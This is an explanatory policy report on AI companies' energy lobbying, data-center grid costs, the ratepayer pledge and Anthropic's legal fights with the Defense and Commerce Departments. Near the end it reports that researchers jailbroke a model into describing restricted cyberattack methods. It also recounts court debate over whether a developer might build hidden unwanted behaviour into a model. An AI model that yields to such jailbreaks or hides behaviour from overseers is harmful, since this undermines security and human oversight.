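AI companies need a lot of electricity soon, so they would benefit from having every source available, as Anthropic argued in July 2025. It said solar, batteries and geothermal power might be the most economical choices for AI training over the next few years, and warned that limiting developers to some power sources would make American AI less competitive.

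The AI Action Plan favored fossil fuels and nuclear power, and critics warned that it could slow the growth of new power supply (Plautz and Marshall, 2025, *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*). Trump's permitting order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar, among the projects that can qualify. It also includes other "dispatchable baseload" sources, meaning plants that can run whenever operators need them.

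Congress also ended tax credits for wind and solar projects early, in the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025. While the bill was before Congress, The Information reported that technology, utility and energy companies had for months avoided lobbying for the credits because they feared Trump. The companies then started a large campaign to save the credits, but by that point few Republicans were prepared to defy the president.

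OpenAI's papers suggest similar caution. Its March 2025 list of projects for AI Economic Zones included solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. When OpenAI (2025) described the zones again in June, it kept nuclear and solar, added power plants and substations, and dropped wind farms. This is weak evidence of caution, because OpenAI may have decided that wind was less useful for data centers. Still, OpenAI dropped the energy source Trump disliked most. In January 2026 he told oil executives, "My goal is to not allow any windmill to be built".

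The companies may have stayed silent for reasons other than fear. They could get power from gas, which the administration supported, so losing wind farms hurt them less than a quarrel with the president might have. Each company could also hope that another would complain first.

The dispute over wind then set back a deal on faster permits, which the companies wanted more than wind power. The House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025, but only after Republican leaders made a deal with opponents of offshore wind that let the administration keep blocking projects it disliked. That month the administration halted construction of five offshore wind projects. Senate Democrats responded by pausing talks on a permitting deal (Brugger, 2026, *Can Big Tech save the permitting talks?*). They saw little point in agreeing to faster permits if the president could still stop a project already under construction.

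Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the Democratic negotiators, asked AI companies to tell the White House that they wanted electricity "treated fairly, irrespective of source". He said the companies were only beginning to take part in the talks. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition replied that permitting had long been the group's top policy priority, but that it didn't argue over which power sources were better. He wouldn't describe the group's contacts with the administration.

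Both men could be right. The industry had lobbied for faster permits, but Whitehouse wanted it to take the riskier step of criticizing Trump's treatment of wind. It isn't clear that such criticism would have worked, since Senator Martin Heinrich, another Democratic negotiator, doubted that the administration was making logical decisions about energy. Representative Bruce Westerman, the bill's Republican sponsor, argued for a deal on the grounds that, without a change in the law, a future administration could cancel the projects Trump had approved.

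The talks were still stalled in mid-January 2026. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so a permitting law will need Democratic support as well as Trump's signature. The AI companies' silence on wind may therefore have hurt their chances of getting one.

### How much credit the companies deserve

Many of the administration's actions match the companies' requests, and the companies have sometimes claimed credit for this. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's March submission. But the submission's permitting requests, such as faster reviews and the use of federal property, were general ones that many other groups would have supported.

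Anthropic's detailed requests match the permitting order more closely, particularly on nationwide wetlands permits and military land. Anthropic published them in a report on July 21, 2025, two days before Trump signed the order, so it is very unlikely that staff wrote the order in response to the report. Anthropic may have made the same suggestions privately earlier, but the documents don't show that it did.

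The administration also had its own reasons to build quickly. Trump wanted to beat China in AI, and he already favored fossil fuels. On his first day in office, almost two months before the labs' submissions, he signed an order to expand energy production and simplify NEPA reviews. Biden, who had very different views on energy, had also ordered agencies to find federal sites for AI data centers.

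The companies knew all this and wrote their requests accordingly, so some of the requests match Trump's policies because they asked for what he already planned to do. Anthropic's March submission praised the administration's energy policy. OpenAI's March submission supported financing ideas that, according to OpenAI, the administration had already proposed. OpenAI's October letter also welcomed an EPA plan to change the rules on starting construction. The EPA had announced the plan before the letter and formally proposed it the following May.

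Other industries wanted similar policies. In November 2025, a coalition led by an Oklahoma energy institute and a Washington lobbying firm met Energy Secretary Chris Wright and a senior Interior Department official to discuss power for AI (Bravender, 2025, *Energy alliance huddles with Trump officials on powering AI*). Gas producers and turbine makers gain from fast approvals no matter which AI lab leads the field.

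The best evidence of the companies' influence comes from cases where they and the administration wanted different things. The administration got its way on wind, solar and the tax credits, and it rejected a guarantee within two days of Friar's remark. This suggests that the companies had little power to change Trump's mind, though the evidence is limited because they barely tried on wind. They probably had more influence over details and priorities, such as which permits agencies tackled first.

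The xAI case is different because the Justice Department intervened for one company, whose owner, Elon Musk, is one of the largest Republican donors. A general preference for fast construction doesn't fully explain that choice. The Pentagon official's support suggests the government may also have wanted the computing power for military reasons. There is no public evidence that Musk asked for the intervention.

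## Connecting to the grid and paying for it

Companies build their own gas plants partly to avoid waiting for the grid. A data center that does connect may need new substations and power lines, and the AI companies and the Trump administration both say that households shouldn't pay for them. Nobody can enforce the companies' national promise, so whether households pay depends mostly on state regulators, market rules and utility contracts.

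### How a large user connects

A data center usually buys power through a local utility, which arranges for high-voltage transmission lines to carry it to the site. In much of the country a regional grid operator manages those lines and runs the wholesale power market. The largest is PJM, which covers 13 states. A typical connection has five steps:

1. **Application.** The company tells the utility how much power it wants, where and when. The utility normally requests transmission service on its behalf.
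2. **Study.** Engineers check whether the existing grid could carry the extra power under difficult conditions, such as a heat wave.
3. **Upgrades.** They list what needs building. Some of it, such as the site's own substation, serves only the data center. Network upgrades strengthen shared parts of the grid, so other customers use them too.
4. **Agreement.** The parties settle who pays, and what the company owes if it uses less power than planned or never opens.
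5. **Construction.** The utility or the transmission owner builds the upgrades. The company may get some power sooner if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is short.

Most grid operators wrote their rules for towns and factories that grew slowly. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) explains that these rules generally don't distinguish gradual growth from a sudden jump in demand caused by one very large user.

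FERC oversees how grid operators divide transmission costs among utilities and other transmission customers, and state commissions decide how each utility divides its share among homes and businesses. FERC says it leaves it to the states to prevent cost shifting among retail customers. So even if federal rules charge the full cost of an upgrade to the utility that serves the data center, a state can let that utility spread the cost across its other customers.

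### An example with $1 billion of upgrades

Suppose a 1 GW data center needs $1 billion of upgrades, and the utility recovers the money in equal yearly payments over 20 years at 7 percent interest. The yearly payment is

$1 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻²⁰) ≈ $94.4 million.

If 2 million households pay the full charge for the upgrades, each pays about $47 a year, or $4 a month. If the data center pays it instead, its electricity costs would rise by about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, assuming it runs at full power all year and uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours.

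The bigger risk is that the data center closes early. After five years it would have paid $472 million, but most of that would have gone to interest, leaving about $860 million of the original $1 billion unpaid. The contract determines what happens to that balance.

| Arrangement | What the data center pays | What each household pays |
|---|---|---|
| Households bear all the costs | Nothing | $47 a year for 20 years |
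| Data center pays and stays open | $94 million a year for 20 years | Nothing |
| It closes after five years, with no further obligation | $94 million a year for five years | $47 a year for 15 years |
| It closes after five years, with a ten-year minimum contract | $94 million a year for ten years | $47 a year for ten years |
| It closes after five years and owes the unpaid balance | $94 million a year for five years, then $860 million | Nothing |

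The example leaves out taxes and maintenance, and in practice other businesses would share the cost. A new customer might also take over the connection. The last two arrangements work only if the company can still pay, so a utility may want collateral as well as a contract, especially from a small developer with one large project.

### Higher market prices

The Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that data centers can also raise bills by pushing up the market price of electricity. This can happen even when a data center pays for all its own wires.

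PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. Suppose a region needs 100,000 megawatts (MW) and the auction price is $100 per megawatt per day. A new data center adds 1,000 MW of demand, and the price rises to $120 because the region has to call on more expensive plants. The data center pays about $44 million a year for its own capacity. Everyone else pays $20 more per megawatt per day, which comes to

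100,000 MW × $20 × 365 days = $730 million a year.

The data center has paid its own capacity bill in full, but its arrival has cost other customers more than 16 times that amount. The increase in this example is assumed, and it could be much smaller in a region with plenty of spare power plants. A company can avoid the problem by adding enough new supply to the same market by the time its data center opens.

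### Have data centers raised bills?

US electricity prices rose 7.1 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to the Kleinman Center. The center says several reports point to large AI data centers as the main cause. A national average can't establish that data centers are the main cause, because fuel prices and replacing old equipment also affect bills.

The Kleinman Center says customers in seven PJM states are covering $4.4 billion in transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024. The Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, attributes a much larger cost to data centers' effect on capacity prices. In *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, Chilsen (2026) writes for the group that data centers cost consumers $29.4 billion in recent auctions.

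If both figures are right, market prices have cost PJM customers nearly seven times as much as the transmission upgrades. The comparison is rough, since the figures cover different areas and periods. The larger figure comes from a consumer advocate and, like any such estimate, depends on a judgment about what prices would have been without the data centers.

A widely quoted Bloomberg analysis found that wholesale electricity in areas near data centers cost up to 267 percent more than it had five years earlier. Willison quotes the figure in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, a post about Anthropic. The figure is the top of a range and measures wholesale prices, which make up only part of a household's bill.

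Data centers can also lower rates. Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $1 billion and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center buys another 5 billion kilowatt-hours and adds $300 million in yearly costs. The average rate falls to $1.3 billion ÷ 15 billion, or 8.7 cents, because the data center helps pay for equipment the utility already had. If the data center added more than $500 million in costs, the average rate would rise.

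Customers don't automatically get the benefit. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, argues that some utilities use updated costs but older, lower sales figures when they ask for new rates. In the example, the utility would divide $1.3 billion by the old 10 billion kilowatt-hours and charge 13 cents. It would collect $650 million a year more than its costs until regulators corrected the rate.

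Some evidence suggests that growth in electricity use has held prices down. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Ryan Wiser, found in 2025 that average retail prices generally rose less in states where electricity use grew more between 2019 and 2024. But they studied growth of every kind, and the period ended before prices rose sharply in 2025. Southern Company, a large utility group in the Southeast, says growth has lowered bills for its existing customers, but it profits from selling more power.

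These findings are compatible. A data center is more likely to lower rates where a utility has spare equipment and a strict contract, and more likely to raise them where power is scarce and the market price applies to everyone. PJM is the clearest case of the latter. The consulting firm ICF forecasts that increased electricity demand will raise utility bills 15 to 40 percent by 2030, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, Associated Press, 2026).

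### FERC and the grid operators

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting users of more than 20 MW to the grid. FERC asked for comments on his main ideas, including whether users that agree to cut their demand at busy times could have their connection studies finished within 60 days. It also asked whether large users should pay the full cost of their upgrades and then be repaid through credits over time. Credits would weaken the protection for households. In the $1 billion example, the data center would pay first, but other customers could end up covering much of the cost.

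Nearly 200 companies, agencies and other groups commented, according to the energy research group RMI, and FERC's staff reviewed more than 3,500 pages. OpenAI had welcomed Wright's move within days. Three months before the move, Anthropic had suggested that the president could, as a last resort, order utilities to connect AI data centers. State regulators opposed the possible expansion of federal power.

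On June 18, 2026, FERC took a narrower approach than Wright had suggested. It issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, giving each 60 days to defend its rules or propose new ones. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". The Department of Energy (2026) applauded the orders anyway.

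The orders cover new users of at least 50 MW that connect to high-voltage lines. Wilson and Li explain that FERC encouraged studies lasting 60 to 90 days and financial commitments that grow as a project advances, to discourage speculative requests. FERC also proposed standard agreements requiring minimum payments toward upgrades, so that other customers wouldn't have to pay for them if a data center never opened or used less power than planned.

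The protection covers only the six operators' regions, which account for nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand and exclude most of Texas. FERC also said it didn't intend to disrupt agreements that large users had signed or were already negotiating. That gives certainty to the AI companies that acted early, but the protection may come too late to cover some data centers now under construction.

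Wilson and Li call the orders FERC's clearest claim yet to authority over large users' connections, although White & Case reads them to mean that FERC claimed no new jurisdiction. The two mostly agree on substance. FERC relied on its existing power over transmission service and left retail rates and the location of power plants to the states.

That boundary soon became a problem for PJM. In August PJM proposed a rule for data centers and other new users of at least 50 MW without their own power supply. From June 2027, they would be the first to lose some power when the grid was under stress, and PJM would stop counting them in its capacity auctions. In the auction example above, that would keep the price at $100, because the region would no longer buy capacity for the data center. Chilsen called the change a "big win for consumers".

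FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, saying that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC had told grid operators to prevent cost shifting, but the legal limit on federal power led it to reject one of the stronger proposals for doing that. A state could still try something similar for its own utilities.

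PJM had also planned a special purchase of power supplies after falling short of its reserve target. It was due to start taking offers on September 30, but FERC approved only part of the plan and raised concerns about who would pay. PJM delayed the purchase, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said that PJM's purchase could be as small as 630 MW by November, down 91 percent from 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large users' demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If PJM had bought the full amount in September, customers could have been paying for plants that nobody needed, unless data centers had signed contracts to cover the cost.

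Grid operators responded to the June orders on November 16. PJM wants to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, requiring users to bring their own supply, and disclosing costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM's review would take much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had encouraged, though it covers more work. Patel (2026) counts five operators with proposals in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. FERC must now decide whether to accept the proposals. More than a year after Wright's request, the companies have a process that may eventually speed up connections, but not the national rule he suggested.

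### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

While FERC was considering Wright's request, the White House asked the companies to sign its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), which has five clauses. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on March 4, 2026.

| Clause | What the companies promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Power supply | To build, bring or buy new supply for their new demand and pay its full cost | Whether the supply must be ready when the data center opens, or be in the same market |
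| 2. Grid upgrades | To pay for all the new delivery equipment their data centers need, including "adequate network upgrade costs" | What share of a network upgrade is adequate when other customers use it too |
| 3. Rates | To negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the power | How long the payments last, and what happens if a company fails |
| 4. Local jobs | To hire locally and set up training programs | How many jobs, and how much money |
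| 5. Reliability | To work with grid operators and offer backup power in shortages "whenever possible" | Who decides what is possible, and whether the companies get paid for it |

The first clause addresses the effect on market prices, and the second covers the cost of wires. The third covers early closure and may be the most useful because it points toward contracts and state-approved rates that regulators can enforce. The pledge itself has no penalties, deadlines or reporting requirements, and it doesn't specify who would judge whether a company had kept it.

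The president's description of the pledge is stronger than its text. *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (Trump, 2026) declares that the companies "guarantee" their energy needs won't increase household electricity costs, and makes the commitments national policy, but it adds no way for a household or a regulator to enforce that guarantee. At the signing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the companies were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people". In practice that accountability is political, much like that of the safety accord six AI companies signed in September.

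Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that favors lower taxes, defended the voluntary approach in comments collected in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*. He said companies should be free to choose between adding power plants, paying for upgrades and negotiating rates. Among the signers quoted in the same document, only xAI gave a capacity figure, promising to develop 1.2 GW as its supercomputer's main power source and to do the same for every additional data center. That could protect customers from higher electricity bills, though the company's turbines near Memphis show that neighbors may still breathe dirtier air.

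Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy market experts doubted from the start that the pledge would shield households. The capacity example helps explain why. If a company's promised power plant opens two years after its data center, other customers may pay higher prices in the meantime, even though the company eventually keeps its promise.

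Trump expanded the pledge on July 23. Boak and Daly report that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed by then, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. All the governors were Republicans. Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that Democratic governors said the White House hadn't contacted them.

The EPA (2026) says the expanded pledge covers 80 percent of all power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure seems to describe how much power the signers deliver, and it doesn't measure how much of their own costs data centers have paid. Bringing in utilities and governors could still be useful, because they help set the terms that the technology companies can only promise to negotiate.

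### Anthropic's separate promise

Anthropic wasn't among the seven companies that signed in March. The government had banned Anthropic's tools the month before, which might explain why. The EPA's July announcement and the Associated Press report on the expansion don't list every signer, and neither names Anthropic, so it isn't clear whether the company joined later.

Anthropic had already made its own promise on February 11 (Plautz, 2026, *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*). It says it will pay for 100 percent of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, through higher monthly electricity charges. It also says it will "work to" bring new power supply online. Where that supply isn't ready, it plans to estimate how much its demand has raised prices and cover the increase.

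That last commitment is more specific than anything in the White House pledge, and it addresses the two-year gap described above. To honor it in full in the capacity example, Anthropic would owe other customers $730 million a year, and it would have to agree with utilities and outside experts on the estimate. The full commitments apply to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own work. For leased space in existing data centers, the company is only "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. Neither Anthropic's promise nor the White House pledge sets a penalty for breaking it.

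### Rules that would bind the companies

Congress has considered making such promises compulsory. When Anthropic made its promise, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, was already pushing a bill to make AI companies cover the costs of expansion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction*. In September the House passed a ratepayer protection bill. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that it was unlikely to clear the Senate before the midterms. Unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

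Accounts of the bill's strength differ. Boak and Daly wrote in July that it would require data centers to bear the cost of grid upgrades, but E&E News reported that it required states only to consider protections. A state that only has to consider a rule can reject it. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the House bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states.

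States can already impose binding terms through special rates for large users, often called large-load tariffs. These can require long contracts with minimum payments, like the ten-year arrangement in the table above. Once a state commission approves a tariff, the utility must apply it, and the customer must pay whether or not it signed a pledge. Dozens of state legislatures and commissions have moved to make data centers pay for their electricity, including the cost of new power plants or transmission upgrades. In May, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses.

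Texas has been more lenient. In September its utility commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave projects more time to reach the stages required before they receive power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Governor Greg Abbott had signed the White House pledge two months earlier. Dropping the fee removes one source of money that the utility would have kept if a project failed. It doesn't necessarily shift costs to households, since the fee may have been meant mainly to discourage speculative requests.

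### How public opposition changed the message

In the Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans didn't want data centers near them, and the opposition crossed party lines. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order in July 2026 to ban construction of large data centers for a year. Opposition also spread to rural Texas, a Republican stronghold, where Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, used the issue against Abbott. Voters worried about electricity bills, but also about water, land, jobs and the use of AI in schools, which promises about rates can't resolve.

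The companies changed what they said as this opposition grew. Protecting households from higher bills wasn't among OpenAI's main requests to the White House in March 2025. By January 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft were promising to cover energy costs, and Anthropic followed in February. Amodei told NBC News that the company should bear these costs rather than the public. The Decoder links these promises to growing political pressure, including a New York bill to pause permits for new data centers.

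The White House made a similar change. According to Fox News, Trump posted about the issue in January and announced the pledge in the State of the Union address on February 24, when affordability was a top concern for voters before the midterms. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, called the pledge "a much better approach to affordability" than Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on new data centers. His comment is fairly direct evidence that the administration wanted an alternative to stricter limits, although officials may also have thought the pledge would lower bills.

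By July Trump was asking others to help persuade the public, telling the executives and governors at the EPA, "You have to convince your community." He also said that household bills would fall because data centers would send spare power to the grid. Boak and Daly judged that the March pledge had done little to reassure voters. In November, voters rejected data centers in nearly every ballot measure about them.

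The companies have been less willing to accept binding rules than to make promises. In California, the industry opposed legislation to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the consumer group the Utility Reform Network, said some of the companies opposing state rules had signed the pledge. The Data Center Coalition also opposed a version of the House bill. If the signers expect to keep their promises anyway, a well-written law should cost them little, and it would also bind competitors that never signed. A company can still reasonably object to a badly written bill while meaning to pay its share.

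## How the government has used its power over Anthropic

In 2026 two federal departments acted against Anthropic in ways that had no clear precedent. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, shut Anthropic out of military work after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models, citing national security.

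### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, at first through Palantir. The Defense Department seemed satisfied with it. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute. Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without human control.

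Those limits became a problem in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei argued that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

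The department's main argument was that it should decide how to use the AI it buys. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told reporters that an AI company couldn't sell to the department and then not let it "do Department of War things". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Mistrust grew that winter after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports, which Anthropic gave the court, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running, although Amodei had already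 told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

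### What Trump and Hegseth ordered

The government responded with three measures, and the later court cases depend on the differences between them:

- **Trump's ban.** On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out.
- **Hegseth's boycott.** About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
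- **The supply-chain risk designation.** In the same post, Hegseth told the department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He made this formal on March 3 under two separate laws.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, gave examples of how far the first two measures reached. The National Endowment for the Arts couldn't have used Claude to design its website. A company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude couldn't have been a defense contractor, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with the military. Lin also wrote that the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

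Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In a leaked memo, Amodei told staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". He also wrote that the department disfavored Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. Lin's rulings don't give the terms of OpenAI's deal, so they don't show whether OpenAI accepted what Anthropic had refused. The deal weakened Anthropic's bargaining position by giving the department another supplier.

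### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the company had to split its case because one of the laws Hegseth used, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged everything else before Lin in San Francisco.

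On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the older law. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and rejected the "Orwellian notion" that a company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. She left the department free to stop using Claude.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. In their *Order* (2026), the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of AI during a war. They didn't decide whether the designation was legal. In practice, the department could keep Anthropic out of defense contracts while other agencies could keep using Claude.

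At a hearing on May 19, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto". Judge Neomi Rao described AI as "a fundamental black box", and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Trump appointed Rao and the third judge, Gregory Katsas, and George H.W. Bush appointed Henderson.

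On August 27, Lin made her ruling final. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused the older law. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". A week later, Michael said publicly that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force because Lin had no power over it.

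On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block military uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As of December 2026, the department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' defense work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban and the boycott. Both cases could go through years of appeals.

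### Why the courts reached different results

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and the courts also reviewed different actions.

| | Lin's court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" a product |
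| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Other actions reviewed | Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott | None |
| Did Anthropic's speech cause the action? | Yes, substantially | No |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, 2–1 |

If Anthropic openly trained its next model to refuse to fire a weapon without human approval, Lin would probably not call this sabotage by an adversary, because the company had not hidden it. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the 2018 law, it could still count as manipulating the product to deny the military a function, because the majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

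Henderson thought this reading was too broad. She argued that "manipulate", which the law lists alongside words such as "sabotage", should likewise cover only deliberate subversion and deception. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the older, narrower law.

The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. The government stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic showed that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic could build unwanted behavior into a later version. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted this concern because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions.

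Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides when to install it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Testing might still miss behavior that appears only in rare situations, so the concern is reasonable. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government singled out Anthropic only because it didn't trust the company.

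The courts disagreed about free speech, and the laws' definitions don't explain why. Both courts considered a memo in which Michael justified the designation. Lin emphasized his complaint that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also pointed out that the military had accepted the same two limits for about two years. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

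The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the department's decision to keep Claude out of its supply chain, and a refused contract term could explain that decision. Lin also had to judge the ban on Claude at every agency and the order forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, which the refused term explains much less well. Michael's complaints about the press are still hard to reconcile with the majority's view, because they appear in the memo that justified the designation itself.

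### The Commerce Department's letter of June 12

Anthropic's next dispute was over who outside the military could use its models. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required US approval before any foreign national, including those living in the United States, could use them. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer within hours, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's citizenship.

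The government didn't publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that Lutnick had most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never sent one this broad, and until then the administration had done little to restrict exports of AI models.

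The letter was also new because it covered the mere use of a model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the letter raised legal questions about whether the government can decide who has access to AI systems. Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, so the courts had little chance to answer those questions.

According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security without giving specifics. The company understood officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*, citing Fortune, says Amazon researchers had gotten a similar model to describe restricted cyberattack methods. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI but is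 also one of its cybersecurity partners.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic called it a "narrow potential jailbreak" and said that applying the same standard across the industry would stop new releases. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and had issued the order "reluctantly" after the company refused.

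Both accounts could be true. The Miami Herald suggests that officials wanted Anthropic to fix every jailbreak, which no developer could have promised to do. But Anthropic could have withdrawn the model or accepted a partial fix that made it less useful. By the end of June, it had chosen the partial fix.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic announced the changes that went with the relaunch, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*:

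- New filters would block more cybersecurity tasks. Some ordinary coding requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, until Anthropic improved the filters.
- The government would get access to future models and safeguards before release, so that it could test them.
- Anthropic would share information about jailbreaks and misuse, and set aside resources for joint research.
- Anthropic would work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

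It isn't clear which of these the government required. Lutnick used the word "approve" even though the government had no general licensing system for AI models. It had used export law to get a say in one company's release.

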